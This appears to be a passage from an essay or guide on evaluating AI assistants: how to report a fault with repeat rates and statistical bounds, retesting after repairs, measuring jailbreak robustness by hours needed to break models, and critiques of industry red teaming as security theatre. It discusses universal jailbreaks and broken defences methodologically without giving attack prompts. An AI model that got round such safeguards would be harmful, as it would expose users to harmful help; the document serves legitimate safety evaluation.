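Take the shop's assistant that should quote a refund period of 30 days. Suppose a tester gets "60 days" in 14 of 50 new conversations with a long message about a gift, and the right answer in all 50 with an equally long message that doesn't mention one. A useful report of this fault contains:

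- the full transcripts, including the correct answers and any documents the application retrieved
- the model version, the date, the system prompt and settings such as temperature
- the repeat rate, here 14 of 50 conversations, or 28%, with a 95% range of roughly 17% to 42%
- the severity, here that a customer who trusts the answer may miss the real deadline and lose the refund

The developer can use the comparison without the gift to look for the cause, and the repeat rate to judge whether a repair has worked. If the tester repeats the 50 conversations after the repair and gets no wrong answers, the rate is now below about 6% by the rule of three. This is a clear improvement on 28%, but lowering that bound to 1% would take 300 clean conversations.

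The retest should cover more than the original message, because different wording may still trigger the fault and the repair may have broken something that used to work. Anthropic's figure of more than 99% applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, and a test of that technique alone would not have revealed the extra false alarms. Where possible, the retest should also involve someone other than the developer. Anthropic says the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable's old and new safeguards and judged both extraordinarily strong.

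### Time needed to find a break

A success rate reveals little about a system that skilled attackers can always break eventually. Xander Davies's talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) instead reports how long his team at the UK AI Security Institute took to break each model. The team looks for universal jailbreaks that reliably produce accurate, harmful help over many exchanges, so a single rude reply doesn't count.

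Davies's team needed about ten minutes to break one model and more than seven hours to break another released six months later. The averages behind a company's safety claims can hide large differences within a single model. One model took around five hours to break for requests about biological misuse but only ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The latest models from different providers took between about 30 minutes and five hours. Davies attributes the progress mainly to companies' investment in safeguards, because more capable models were only slightly more robust in a competition his institute ran with Gray Swan. His team has still broken every model it has tested.

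For an owner, hours are easier to interpret than a percentage. A safeguard that takes a specialist seven hours to break will probably stop a casual attacker, though not a well-funded group. Davies calls the measure rough, and it depends heavily on who is attacking and what they already know. His team broke the ten-minute model with a public attack they already knew, so most of the work had been done before timing began. Once somebody publishes the attack that broke the seven-hour model, later attackers will also be able to skip most of the work.

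The measure also suits people better than programs. Nasr and colleagues note that a program can make orders of magnitude more attempts than a person in the same time, so elapsed time and the number of attempts can rank people and programs in opposite orders. If a team stops after 40 hours without breaking the model, it knows only that breaking it would have taken the team longer than that. A report should therefore give the hours spent, the number of testers, their experience, their access to the system and any attacks they started with.

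### The charge of security theatre

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues doubt that red teaming, as companies describe it in public, can support the claims made for it. They surveyed the research literature and recent exercises in the AI industry. The exercises varied in what they tested, who did the testing, what resources the testers had, and what anyone did with the results, and their purpose was often vague. Feffer and colleagues accept that red teaming can be valuable and that companies may use it well in private. But they argue that treating it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much.

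Later evidence supports parts of this criticism. Of the 22 practitioners Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, 19 tested only single messages, although some harms emerge over a longer conversation. They rarely asked whom a reply might harm, and none had worked with experts outside computer science on red teaming. In 2024, CSET was still asking what red teaming measures.

Companies also cite large amounts of testing to reassure people. When the government acted against Fable, Anthropic replied that internal and outside teams had spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Amazon's finding was narrow, so it doesn't contradict this. But the number of hours measures effort, and a reader who doesn't know what the teams tried can't use it to set an upper limit on how often the safeguards fail.

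Nasr and colleagues agree that no amount of testing can prove a defence robust. They think evaluators should try as hard as possible to break a defence, and that the best result they can report is that they failed. Testing is still worth doing, because a single reproducible attack can refute a claim of safety. Most of the 12 defences they broke had published attack success rates near zero, and the developers' customers were better off knowing those figures were wrong. Amazon's report was also useful, because it led to a new classifier.

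This is a good defence of testing, but it doesn't excuse a company that advertises a clean result as proof of safety. One safeguard is to state the claim, and the result that would refute it, before testing begins. The shop could decide not to launch its assistant if it gets the refund period wrong in 1% or more of ordinary questions, and commission 300 independent trials. If all 300 answers are correct, the shop has good evidence that the error rate is below 1%, but no evidence about whether a dishonest customer could talk the assistant into a refund.
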